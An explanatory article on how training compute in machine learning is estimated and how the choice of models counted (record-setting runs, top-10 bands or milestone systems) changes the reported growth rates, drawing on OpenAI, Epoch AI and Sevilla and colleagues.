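# How to measure frontier progress in machine learning: record-setting models versus milestone systems

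## Training compute and the ways of choosing which models to count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. It is one of the few inputs to progress in artificial intelligence that researchers can quantify, so they use it to measure how fast the field is growing, but their estimates differ widely. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) gave a doubling time of 3.4 months. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled in three years, a result that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) list as a doubling time of more than two years. Their own study, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found a doubling time of about 6 months for milestone systems (models that pass some test of importance) and about 10 months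 for the very largest models. Most of the disagreement comes from which models each study counted, and over which years.

### What the number covers

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that computers store in scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one instruction. *Estimation*, part of the research organisation Epoch AI's guide to its large public database of models, counts that instruction as two FLOP. Some software counts it as one, so confusing the two conventions produces an error of a factor of two.

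Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times as much.

Such figures normally cover only the final training run, which produces the model itself. Developers also run smaller experiments, try out different settings and abandon some runs. This work can take far more compute than the final run, but Sevilla and colleagues left it out because papers often do not report it. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which Google's automated search for the design of a translation model, the Evolved Transformer, took 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about 280 times the compute used to train the medium-sized version of the finished model. Patterson and colleagues add that other models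 can reuse the design, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole search to one of them. For OpenAI, Epoch AI uses a figure of $5 billion for 2024 spending on research and development compute and estimates the final runs of released models separately. Compute for final runs therefore grows at the same rate as all development compute only if final runs keep the same share of the total.

### Two ways of estimating it

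Developers sometimes publish the figure. When they do not, an outsider can estimate it in two ways, both of which OpenAI used in 2018.

One is to count the operations that each training example requires and multiply by the number of examples. For a language model the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The model then has to learn from its error, and this backward pass costs about twice as much. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why: at each layer the computer works out both how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input, and each calculation costs roughly as much as the forward pass. That adds 4 FLOP, which gives the rule

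training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, estimated GPT-3's training compute at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the total is 6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. They left out the attention operation because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the compute.

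The formula should count only the parameters that are active for a given token. Google's Switch Transformer has 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but uses a small fraction of them on each token, and Patterson and colleagues put its training compute at about a quarter of GPT-3's. The formula also needs changing for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) keeps the factor of 6 for ordinary training on text. For reinforcement learning it uses 8, because the model must generate each token (2 FLOP per parameter) before learning from it (6), and 10 if a reference model also has to process the token.

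The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run actually reaches. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large runs. For GPT-3, Patterson and colleagues report 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips running for 14.8 days at a measured 24.6 trillion FLOP/s each, about 20% of the V100's peak of 125 trillion. Multiplying these figures again gives about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI supplied both the measured speed and the total number of operations. An outsider who knew the type and number of chips and the length of the run, but assumed 30% utilisation, would have estimated 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 50% more.

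OpenAI's comparisons of the two methods are fairer. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, counting operations gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and the hardware method gives 5.0 × 10^17. For a 2016-era project that searched for network designs automatically, the estimates are 1.9 × 10^21 and 2.8 × 10^21. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing how fully the chips were used.

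Many companies now disclose too little for either method to work well. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. Its figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports of the training run. If compute grows 5x a year, a 3x error equals about eight months of growth and a 30x error about two years. These errors tend to average out over a hundred models if they aren't all in the same direction, but they may not over seven or eight. Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from a model's test scores, and it advises leaving those entries out of any study of how scores depend on compute.

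### From a list of models to a growth rate

Something that grows exponentially traces a straight line when one plots its logarithm against time. A log-linear fit is the straight line that comes closest to the data points on such a plot:

log10(compute) = a + s × (date in years)

The slope s is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year. The yearly growth factor is 10^s, and the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 / s, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the current trend for the largest language models as 5x a year since 2020, which is 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. A doubling time of 3.4 months gives a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5, which OpenAI rounded to 10.

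| Doubling time | Factor per year | OOM per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | 1.06 | 11 months |
| 5.2 months | 5x | 0.70 | 17 months |
| 6 months | 4x | 0.60 | 20 months |
| 10 months | 2.3x | 0.36 | 33 months |
| 2 years | 1.4x | 0.15 | 6.6 years |

Rounding growth rates to a tenth of an order of magnitude (OOM) can hide real differences. Sevilla and colleagues report that training compute grew by 0.4 OOM a year both for their large-scale models and for the models that set compute records from 2016 to 2022, but it doubled every 9.9 months in the first group and every 8.5 months in the second.

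Every model has the same weight in a fit of this kind, so sixty ordinary models will outweigh ten giant ones. Fewer models also make the estimate less precise. With 98 models from 2010 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2. Their 16 large-scale models gave 9.9 months, with a wider interval of 7.7 to 17.1. Lyzhov compared the largest runs at different dates instead of fitting a line.

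### Which models go on the list

A study can draw its sample in several ways:

- Milestone systems: all models that meet a test of importance, such as citations, a state-of-the-art result, wide use or historical weight.
- Record-setting models: each model whose training compute exceeds that of every model released before it.
- A band of the largest models: for example the top-10 models, those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.
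- Capability records: each model that scores higher on a test or index of ability than any earlier model.

The names for these groups have changed. Epoch AI now calls milestone systems "notable models" and top-10 models "frontier models". In 2022, "large-scale" meant a model trained with far more compute than its contemporaries, at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI now uses the term for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a fixed threshold that GPT-3 had already passed in 2020.

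The criteria for importance have also changed. For a model to qualify by citations alone, Sevilla and colleagues required more than 1,000, whereas Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires more than 5,000. *Inclusion* also admits any model whose training cost exceeds $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater, so a milestone sample chosen under this rule is partly a sample of large models.

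One measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining 41 tests into a single scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record on it in June 2026 with 162.5 points. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out a month later and scored 161.1, among the "other" releases.

The differences are easier to see in an invented list of eight models. The band here is the three largest models at the time of release, because a top ten would include all eight.

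| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Test score | Claim to importance | Milestone | Compute record | Top 3 | Capability record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jan 2020 | 1 × 10^22 | 40 | Best score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Jul 2020 | 5 × 10^22 | 38 | None | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| C | Jan 2021 | 1 × 10^23 | 50 | Best score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Jul 2021 | 2 × 10^21 | 30 | Heavily cited | Yes | – | – | – |
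| E | Jan 2022 | 8 × 10^22 | 55 | Best score | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| F | Jul 2022 | 6 × 10^23 | 54 | None | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| G | Jan 2023 | 3 × 10^22 | 45 | None | – | – | – | – |
| H | Jul 2023 | 4 × 10^23 | 65 | Best score, wide use | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

Only A and C qualify under every rule, and A does so automatically because no model came before it. F is the largest run on the list, but it attracted little notice and scored a point below a much smaller model. It would probably count as a milestone under Epoch AI's newer cost criterion. H is the most capable of the eight but never held the compute record. D, a small model that other researchers cite heavily, counts only as a milestone.

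A line through the four record-setting models rises by 0.66 OOM (4.6x) a year, doubling every 5.5 months. A line through the five milestone systems rises by 0.43 OOM (2.7x) a year, doubling every 8.4 months. These numbers are invented, and with different ones the milestone line could easily have been the steeper of the two.

### Who uses the growth rates

Forecasters extend the fitted line to guess how large training runs will become. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, from May 2024, recommends 4–5x a year as the starting point, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups. That range widens quickly, since five years of growth comes to about 1,000-fold at 4x a year and about 3,100-fold at 5x.

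Companies have to commit to hardware well before they need it. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. In that time the largest run would grow nearly thirtyfold at 5x a year, but only about sixfold if compute doubled every ten months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth itself will slow because larger projects take longer from start to finish.

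The same numbers matter to lawmakers who write compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a model falls under a rule. Some regulatory frameworks use 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI has projected how many notable models will exceed various thresholds through 2030, but cautions that for thresholds far below the largest runs, the number of published models could easily be four times higher, since most models are not notable. How soon a model crosses a new threshold also depends on how fast training compute grows. If a legislature set a threshold at ten times the largest existing run, the first model would cross it after about 17 months if compute grew 5x a year, and after nearly three years if it doubled every ten months.

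## The case for following the largest training runs

Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so the largest training runs are a natural place to look for the frontier. Even Sevilla and colleagues, whose main results come from milestone systems, accept much of this reasoning. In a footnote to their 2022 study, they write that the most compute-intensive models arguably deserve the most attention because they are the most likely to advance the frontier. On this view, a growth rate that includes hundreds of smaller systems mostly describes models that were never going to advance the frontier.

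### How closely capability follows compute

The best recent evidence for the link concerns language models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered results for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted an equation of this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

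The period effect captures techniques that the whole field shares, the developer effect captures a company's private know-how, and the remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%.

In a comparison of the best models from the study's first and last periods, compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% of that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. This is because the top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two periods (3.7 orders of magnitude), while shared improvements in technique were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute (0.9 orders of magnitude).

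The link between compute and scores is much weaker below the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and features specific to individual models explain nearly half. The frontier result also rests on a comparison of two models, and Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, which leaves out reinforcement learning. That omission mattered less when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because initial training on text then made up 90–99% of training compute. But Epoch AI reports that later training methods have been making compute a less reliable proxy for capability.

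Additional compute also yields smaller and smaller gains. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) converted OpenAI's published curve for GPT-4's programming ability into dollars. A model that cost $10 million to train would write a working program about 64% of the time, and a $100 million model about 74%. Extending the curve to a trillion dollars gives only about 91%, while people who adapted GPT-4 to the task had already reached 94.4%. Someone who follows the largest runs can therefore believe that compute drives the frontier without expecting ability to rise by the same amount each year when compute grows at a constant rate.

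### Spending and regulation

The largest runs also show how much developers are willing to spend on one system, which a sample full of cheap academic models would not reveal. Epoch AI broke down the growth of the ten largest models since 2018, about 4.2x a year. The number of chips in a run grew 1.7x a year, the length of a run grew 1.5x, and the chips became 1.4x faster. Together, the first two increases mean that developers devoted about 2.6 times as much chip time to each run every year, which is a decision about money as much as engineering. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projects that the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend in costs continues.

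Regulators have their own reason to track the most capable systems, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. OpenAI argued in 2018 that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it urgent to address safety and the malicious use of AI. A government that planned around the typical model would be preparing for systems far weaker than the ones that worried it most.

### OpenAI's "AI and compute"

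OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), whose main chart is headed "AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero", popularized this way of measuring progress. OpenAI chose the compute used to train a single model over the speed of a single chip and the capacity of the biggest data centre, because it thought this measure was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Total computing capacity could grow without any one model growing with it, because engineers could spread a single training run over only so many chips.

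The chart covers 15 systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. They run from AlexNet in 2012, through translation and speech recognition systems, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs from Google-owned DeepMind that learned board games by playing against themselves. OpenAI found a 300,000-fold increase in compute over the period, whereas doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, or one every 3.4 months over the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which matches OpenAI's line of best fit.

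OpenAI's sample included models that did not set compute records. DQN, a 2013 program that played Atari games, used about one two-hundredth of the compute of AlexNet, released a year earlier. Even though the sample was small and loosely chosen, the trend OpenAI drew from it seems accurate for its period. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to 31 milestone systems from roughly the same years and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2.

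OpenAI attributed the growth partly to chips built for machine learning, but mostly to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Before 2014 most results used between one and eight graphics processors, and from 2014 to 2016 large projects used 10 to 100. After that, methods such as training on much bigger batches of examples let engineers run even more chips in parallel. The largest runs still used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world was spending about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

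It also listed important work that needed very little compute. The original Transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days (about 8 × 10^18 FLOP), some 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero from the same year. In 2019 OpenAI extended the chart back to the perceptron of 1959 and found that compute doubled only about every two years until 2012.

Within two months of the original post, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford such growth. Compute was increasing tenfold each year, while its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. From an estimated $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach $20 billion in roughly four years, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. In five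 or six years it would reach $200 billion, or 1% of the output of the United States. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most ten years, even with a thousandfold gain from specialised chips. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, likewise concluded that developers could not sustain the rate for long, and by then the largest runs had already fallen far below it.

### Lyzhov's objection

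In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI announced it. The compute used in the largest run doubled around ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a model trained with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

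This is a serious problem for anyone who extrapolates from the largest runs, because the forecast failed almost at once even though the fit had looked excellent. But the objection depends on a handful of estimates, which people quickly disputed. Estimates of the compute behind AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays StarCraft, differed by a factor of 40. Lyzhov put it at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. One reader pointed to an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24, which would have left growth roughly on track. Another lowered Lyzhov's figure to 6 × 10^22, because Lyzhov had confused single chips with boards that hold several.

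The figure for AlphaGo Zero has since changed even more. Lyzhov and OpenAI both put it at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20, a few hundred times less. The lower figure would make sense if it leaves out the games the program played against itself to generate training data, which used most of its compute. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero instead of 1.5 times, and the increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero falls from 300,000-fold to about 1,400-fold.

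Without AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in Epoch AI's table at the end of 2017 is GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. GNMT used 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, a doubling every 3.5 months. GPT-3 came 44 months after GNMT and used 47 times as much compute, a doubling every 8 months. On the revised numbers, OpenAI was right about the fast growth up to 2016 and Lyzhov was right that it did not last, but the compute used in the largest runs kept growing at a slower rate.

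### The trouble with fitting a line to records

A single estimate can distort the trend this much because a record is a maximum. Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to record-setting models because outliers are likely to dominate the result. They add that such models reflect expensive efforts to push the state of the art more than the general pressure that drives compute upwards. Their own fit to the seven record-setting models of 2016 to 2022 gave the doubling time of 8.5 months, but the 95% interval ran from 2.3 months, faster than OpenAI's trend, to 19.3 months, close to the old two-year doubling. The result also changed when they left out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master.

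Overestimates and underestimates of training compute do not cancel out in a list of record-setting models. If a researcher estimates a model's compute too low, the model may drop off the list. If the estimate is too high, the model joins the list with a wrong value and also keeps later models off it until one exceeds that value.

The invented list of eight models shows how much one wrong estimate can distort the trend in records. Suppose someone had estimated model C, from January 2021, at 1 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1 × 10^23. Model F, the true record of 2022, would no longer count, and the list of records would end with C. A line through the records, now only A, B and C, would rise 100x a year instead of 4.6x. A line through every model that ranked among the three largest at its release would change much less, from 2.7x to 2.3x a year.

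The main reply to the warning is that an analyst can follow the largest runs by fitting a line to a group of models near the top, rather than tracking only the single largest one. Researchers have set the cutoff for that group in three ways.

### The Z-score rule

Sevilla and colleagues compared each model with others of its time. They took the logarithm of the model's training compute and the logarithms for all the milestone systems published within two years of it, and calculated

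Z = (log10(compute) − average of the logarithms) / standard deviation of the logarithms

A model from 2016 or later counted as large-scale if its training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its contemporaries on a log scale (Z ≥ 0.76). For example, if a model's contemporaries averaged 10^21 FLOP with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the model would need 10^(21 + 0.76 × 1.5), or about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. In a normal distribution, about 22% of models would meet this threshold. In the data for 2016 to 2022, 19 of 79 models (24%) met it.

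The 0.76 threshold has no theoretical basis. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by eye and then looked for a threshold that reproduced their choice. When they lowered it to 0.6 and then to 0.54, the number of large-scale models rose from 20 to 26 and 32, and the doubling time rose from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each fit.

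More seriously, the threshold depends on the small models in the database. Adding a batch of small academic systems lowers the average and changes the standard deviation, so a model can enter or leave the large-scale group even though neither it nor its largest rivals have changed.

### Lohn's rule

Lohn kept every model that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. Epoch AI later described the rule as covering models "within 10%" of the record, which a reader could take to mean at least 90% of it. After a record of 10^24 FLOP, Lohn's rule includes models that used at least 10^23 FLOP, while the other reading would include only those that used at least 9 × 10^23.

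Lohn's band excludes small models, so adding them to the database has no effect on it. But its cutoff depends on a single record. In September 2021 Google's FLAN 137B, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, broke the previous record of 3.7 × 10^23. On those figures, Lohn's cutoff rose more than fivefold in a day, from 3.7 × 10^22 to 2.0 × 10^23. If the estimate for FLAN is too high, the cutoff will stay too high until a larger model replaces it.

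Lohn found that a line with a kink, steep at first and flatter later, fitted these models much better than a straight one. He compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters. Lohn treats a BIC difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence, and the difference here was 32 in favour of the kinked line. He read the slowdown as a sign that diminishing returns had made companies more reluctant to spend. He also pointed to the lengthening gaps between OpenAI's main models, which were about 250 days from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 500 from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 1,000 from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

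Regulators could set compute thresholds relative to the largest training run. A fixed threshold covers more models every year as compute grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, by the end of 2028. In the median forecast, a threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest run to date would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, so a regulator could plan its staffing.

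### Epoch AI's top 10

Epoch AI replaced the Z-score rule with a simple ranking. A model enters the sample if fewer than ten earlier models used more compute, and it stays there even if it drops out of the top ten when later models use more compute.

One wrong estimate can take up only one of the ten places. When FLAN 137B arrived, the compute a new model needed to enter the top 10 in Epoch AI's table rose 16%, from 5.8 × 10^22 to 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, while Lohn's cutoff rose more than 400%. The drawback is that how far the top 10 extends below the record depends on how many models are close to it. ST-MoE, a Google language model from February 2022, took 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 15% of FLAN's compute. That was enough to qualify under Lohn's rule, but ten models in the table had already used more, so ST-MoE came eleventh.

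Epoch AI says it prefers the top-10 ranking because it is less sensitive to outliers and small models, and because it better matches an intuitive idea of the frontier. On the same data up to May 2024, the old Z-score rule would have given growth of 3.7x a year (doubling every 6.4 months), while the top-10 ranking gave 5.3x (doubling every 5 months). Over five years, growth would be about 700-fold at the Z-score rate and about 4,200-fold at the top-10 rate.

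### How fast the ten largest have grown

Epoch AI's 2024 study fitted lines to the top 10 for several periods, and to smaller groups.

| Models fitted | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest at release | From 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Ten largest, after the slowdown | From about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| Ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |
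| OpenAI's largest | From August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5–10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's largest | From July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8–6.1x |
| Meta AI's largest | From July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8–10.1x |

The figure of 5.3x a year averages over a slowdown that Lohn had also found. In all 1,000 of Epoch AI's random resamples of the data, a line with a change of slope fit better than a single straight line. The date of the change is much less certain, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019. The growth rate after the change also depends on which models are included and what kind of line is fitted. Epoch AI's preferred estimate of 4.2x excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers it to 3.3x. Without them, allowing the line to jump as well as change slope gives 4.8x. A cautious conclusion is that the training compute of the ten largest models has grown somewhere between 3x and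 5x a year since about 2018.

Epoch AI tentatively offers one explanation for the slowdown. In the early 2010s researchers used far less compute than they could easily get, so once deep learning proved useful they could scale up fast on small clusters of chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain. If this is right, the growth that OpenAI measured in 2018 came largely from researchers starting to use compute that was already within reach, and extrapolating it was a mistake for a reason that more data points would not have revealed.

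Ten is an arbitrary cutoff, so Epoch AI repeated the fit for every cutoff from 5 to 20. Growth over the whole period always fell between 5.15x and 5.44x a year, and a line with a break always fit better than a straight one. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the samples overlap heavily. The five largest models at any time are also among the twenty largest, and so are most of the outliers. Still, it shows that the exact cutoff matters little when using a ranking. Whether to use a ranking at all matters much more, as the gap between 3.7x and 5.3x shows.

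Individual companies have also scaled up quickly, which suggests that the frontier's growth did not come only from new firms entering with ever larger models. For each company, Epoch AI took the models that had ranked among the ten largest of its own releases and found growth of about 5x a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about 7x at Meta. The intervals are wide enough that all three companies could have been growing at the same rate. A fit to OpenAI's five main GPT models alone is even less certain, giving 10.9x a year with an interval from 4x to nearly 63x.

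### The current figure

Epoch AI's headline trend now covers only language models and starts in 2020, because including earlier years would mix two different growth rates. Language models began far smaller than the largest systems of other kinds, such as game-playing programs, and for some years they grew around 10x a year. They caught up with the overall frontier at about the time of GPT-3, and the growth of the ten largest then fell to about 5x a year.

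The current growth rate of 5x a year, with a 90% interval from 4x to 6x, comes from a fit to the five largest models. Epoch AI puts the total rise along that trend at about 10,000-fold. In April 2025 it defined frontier models as the top five at release, but its current documentation uses the top ten. Its sensitivity test suggests that this choice changes the growth rate very little.

The rise from 4.2x to 5x doesn't show that growth has sped up again, because one figure covers models of every kind from about 2018, the other covers language models from 2020, and their intervals overlap between 4x and 4.9x. Missing data is a bigger problem. To keep up with the trend, a run about five times as large as Grok 4 would have to follow it within a year. If its developer did not release enough detail for an estimate, the run would be missing from the fit. Losing a few models this way would do little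 harm to a study of a hundred milestone systems, but it would seriously weaken a study of the top five.

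## The case for following all milestone systems

A sample of a hundred or more milestone systems gives a much steadier trend than a short list of the largest runs. It covers work by both universities and companies, and includes systems that recognise speech, predict protein structures or forecast the weather as well as chatbots. Its growth rate shows how fast the compute needed for important work has risen across the whole field, whereas a new record may show only that one company was willing to pay for it.

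Following milestone systems also avoids selecting models by the quantity under study. Someone who follows the largest runs picks models for their compute and then measures how compute has grown. Milestone systems are instead chosen by citations and state-of-the-art results, which have no fixed connection with size.

The steadiness is easy to calculate. In a log-linear fit, an error in one model's compute changes the slope by

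error × (model's date − average date) / sum of the squares of (each date − average date)

with the error in orders of magnitude and the dates in years. Suppose the estimate for the newest model is 100 times too high, an error of 2 OOM. Among 98 models spread evenly over 12 years, that adds 0.01 OOM a year to the slope and about 2% to the yearly growth factor. Among seven models spread evenly over six years, it adds 0.21 OOM a year, which raises the growth factor by more than 60%.

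Compute also grew at similar rates across much of the field. From 2009 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 6.0 months for 25 vision systems and 6.8 months for 19 systems from smaller fields such as speech, driving and robotics. Compute for language systems doubled somewhat faster. Games were the exception, because the estimate for 13 game-playing systems was so uncertain that its interval included falling compute.

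### The 2022 study

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* covers 123 systems released between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn from data, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one of four other criteria, which were more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important state-of-the-art result, or deployment in a notable setting such as a major search engine. Sevilla and colleagues found candidates in literature reviews, histories of the field, older datasets, highly cited conference papers and suggestions from individuals. When several papers described the same system, they kept the most influential one.

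They then dropped five systems that used far less compute than their contemporaries (more than two standard deviations below), often from new fields such as poker or the card game Hanabi. They kept the unusually large systems because they wanted to study models that advance the frontier. Even this broad sample therefore leaned slightly towards larger systems.

To put an interval around each growth rate, the researchers refitted the line 1,000 times. Each time, they drew systems at random from the dataset, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. They chose a factor of two because their two ways of estimating compute had differed by about that much on the few papers where they tried both.

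This adjustment has little effect on the result because it moves a typical estimate by about 0.15 orders of magnitude, while systems from the same year often differ by several. It also treats the errors as independent. When a paper did not report how fully it had used its chips, Sevilla and colleagues often assumed 10%. If that guess was too low by the same factor every year, the trend line would be too low but have the right slope. The slope would also be wrong if utilisation improved over the years and the guess did not, and the random adjustment would not reveal this. A factor of two also looks optimistic now that Epoch AI allows a factor of three even for the estimates it labels "confident".

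The main results were these:

| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2–31.3 |
| 2010–2022 | All | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0–6.2 |
| 2010–2022 | All except large-scale | 77 | 5.6 months | 5.1–6.2 |
| Late 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

Before 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. After 2010, it doubled almost four times as often. There is no sudden jump in the data that would date the change, but starting the faster period in 2012, the year of AlexNet, only changes the doubling time from 5.6 months to 5.7.

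### Did the largest models break away?

The study's least certain finding is its third era, the "Large-Scale Era". Sevilla and colleagues argued that in late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, large companies trained systems far bigger than the existing trend predicted. They put the gap at 10- to 100-fold in one passage and at 100- to 1,000-fold in another.

They had two reasons for treating these systems separately. The first was that the trend in the remaining systems changed little, with a doubling time of 5.3 months before 2016 and 5.9 months afterwards. The second was that companies seemed to have begun funding a few flagship projects on a new scale, as outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and AlphaStar at $12 million.

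But they wrote that they were not confident in the distinction, which they had first drawn by eye. The same data fit a single trend that doubled about every four months until the end of 2017 and slowed slightly after that. The slower growth of the large-scale group might be noise, since the group contained so few models. If it was real, they thought it might be due to the global chip shortage, the difficulty of engineering very large runs, limited budgets or unpublished models.

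When Sevilla and colleagues presented the study on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called StellaAthena was also sceptical. She said they seemed to have given a separate label to a handful of each year's most expensive models, and asked why Microsoft's Turing-NLG or Google's Switch Transformer did not count as large-scale. Sevilla conceded that the choice was "half intuition and half convenience" and that both models could reasonably be classified either way. He still defended the split because combining the two groups would make compute appear to grow very fast until 2017 and then slow down, without explaining the jumps around 2016.

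Later revisions to the data make those jumps less impressive. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Fan, the version from October 2015, at 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, only about a quarter more than the figure for SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014. From SNM-skip to Google's GNMT in September 2016, the compute used in the largest run grew 22-fold, doubling every 4.9 months, which is close to the ordinary trend. On these figures, the largest models either separated from that trend about a year earlier than the study reported or never did.

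The study's main result, a doubling time of 5.6 months for 2010 to 2022, is the same with or without the large-scale models.

### Adding more models

StellaAthena also suspected that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to "wildly divergent conclusions". Sevilla replied that changing which papers he excluded had made no significant difference. Epoch AI's May 2024 update is a better test because it used 333 estimates for models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the original.

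| Data up to | Estimates | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 98 | 4.4x | 3.8–5.3x (95%) |
| May 2024 | 333 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x (90%) |
| September 2025 | 428 | 4.7x | 4.3–5.2x (90%) |

The growth rate barely changed when the sample more than tripled, which makes it unlikely that the result depended on a lucky choice of papers. The test isn't fully independent, because the database grew out of the original dataset and much the same people chose the additions. Epoch AI's page gives two values for the newest figure in the table, 4.4x a year in the headline and 4.7x in the results further down.

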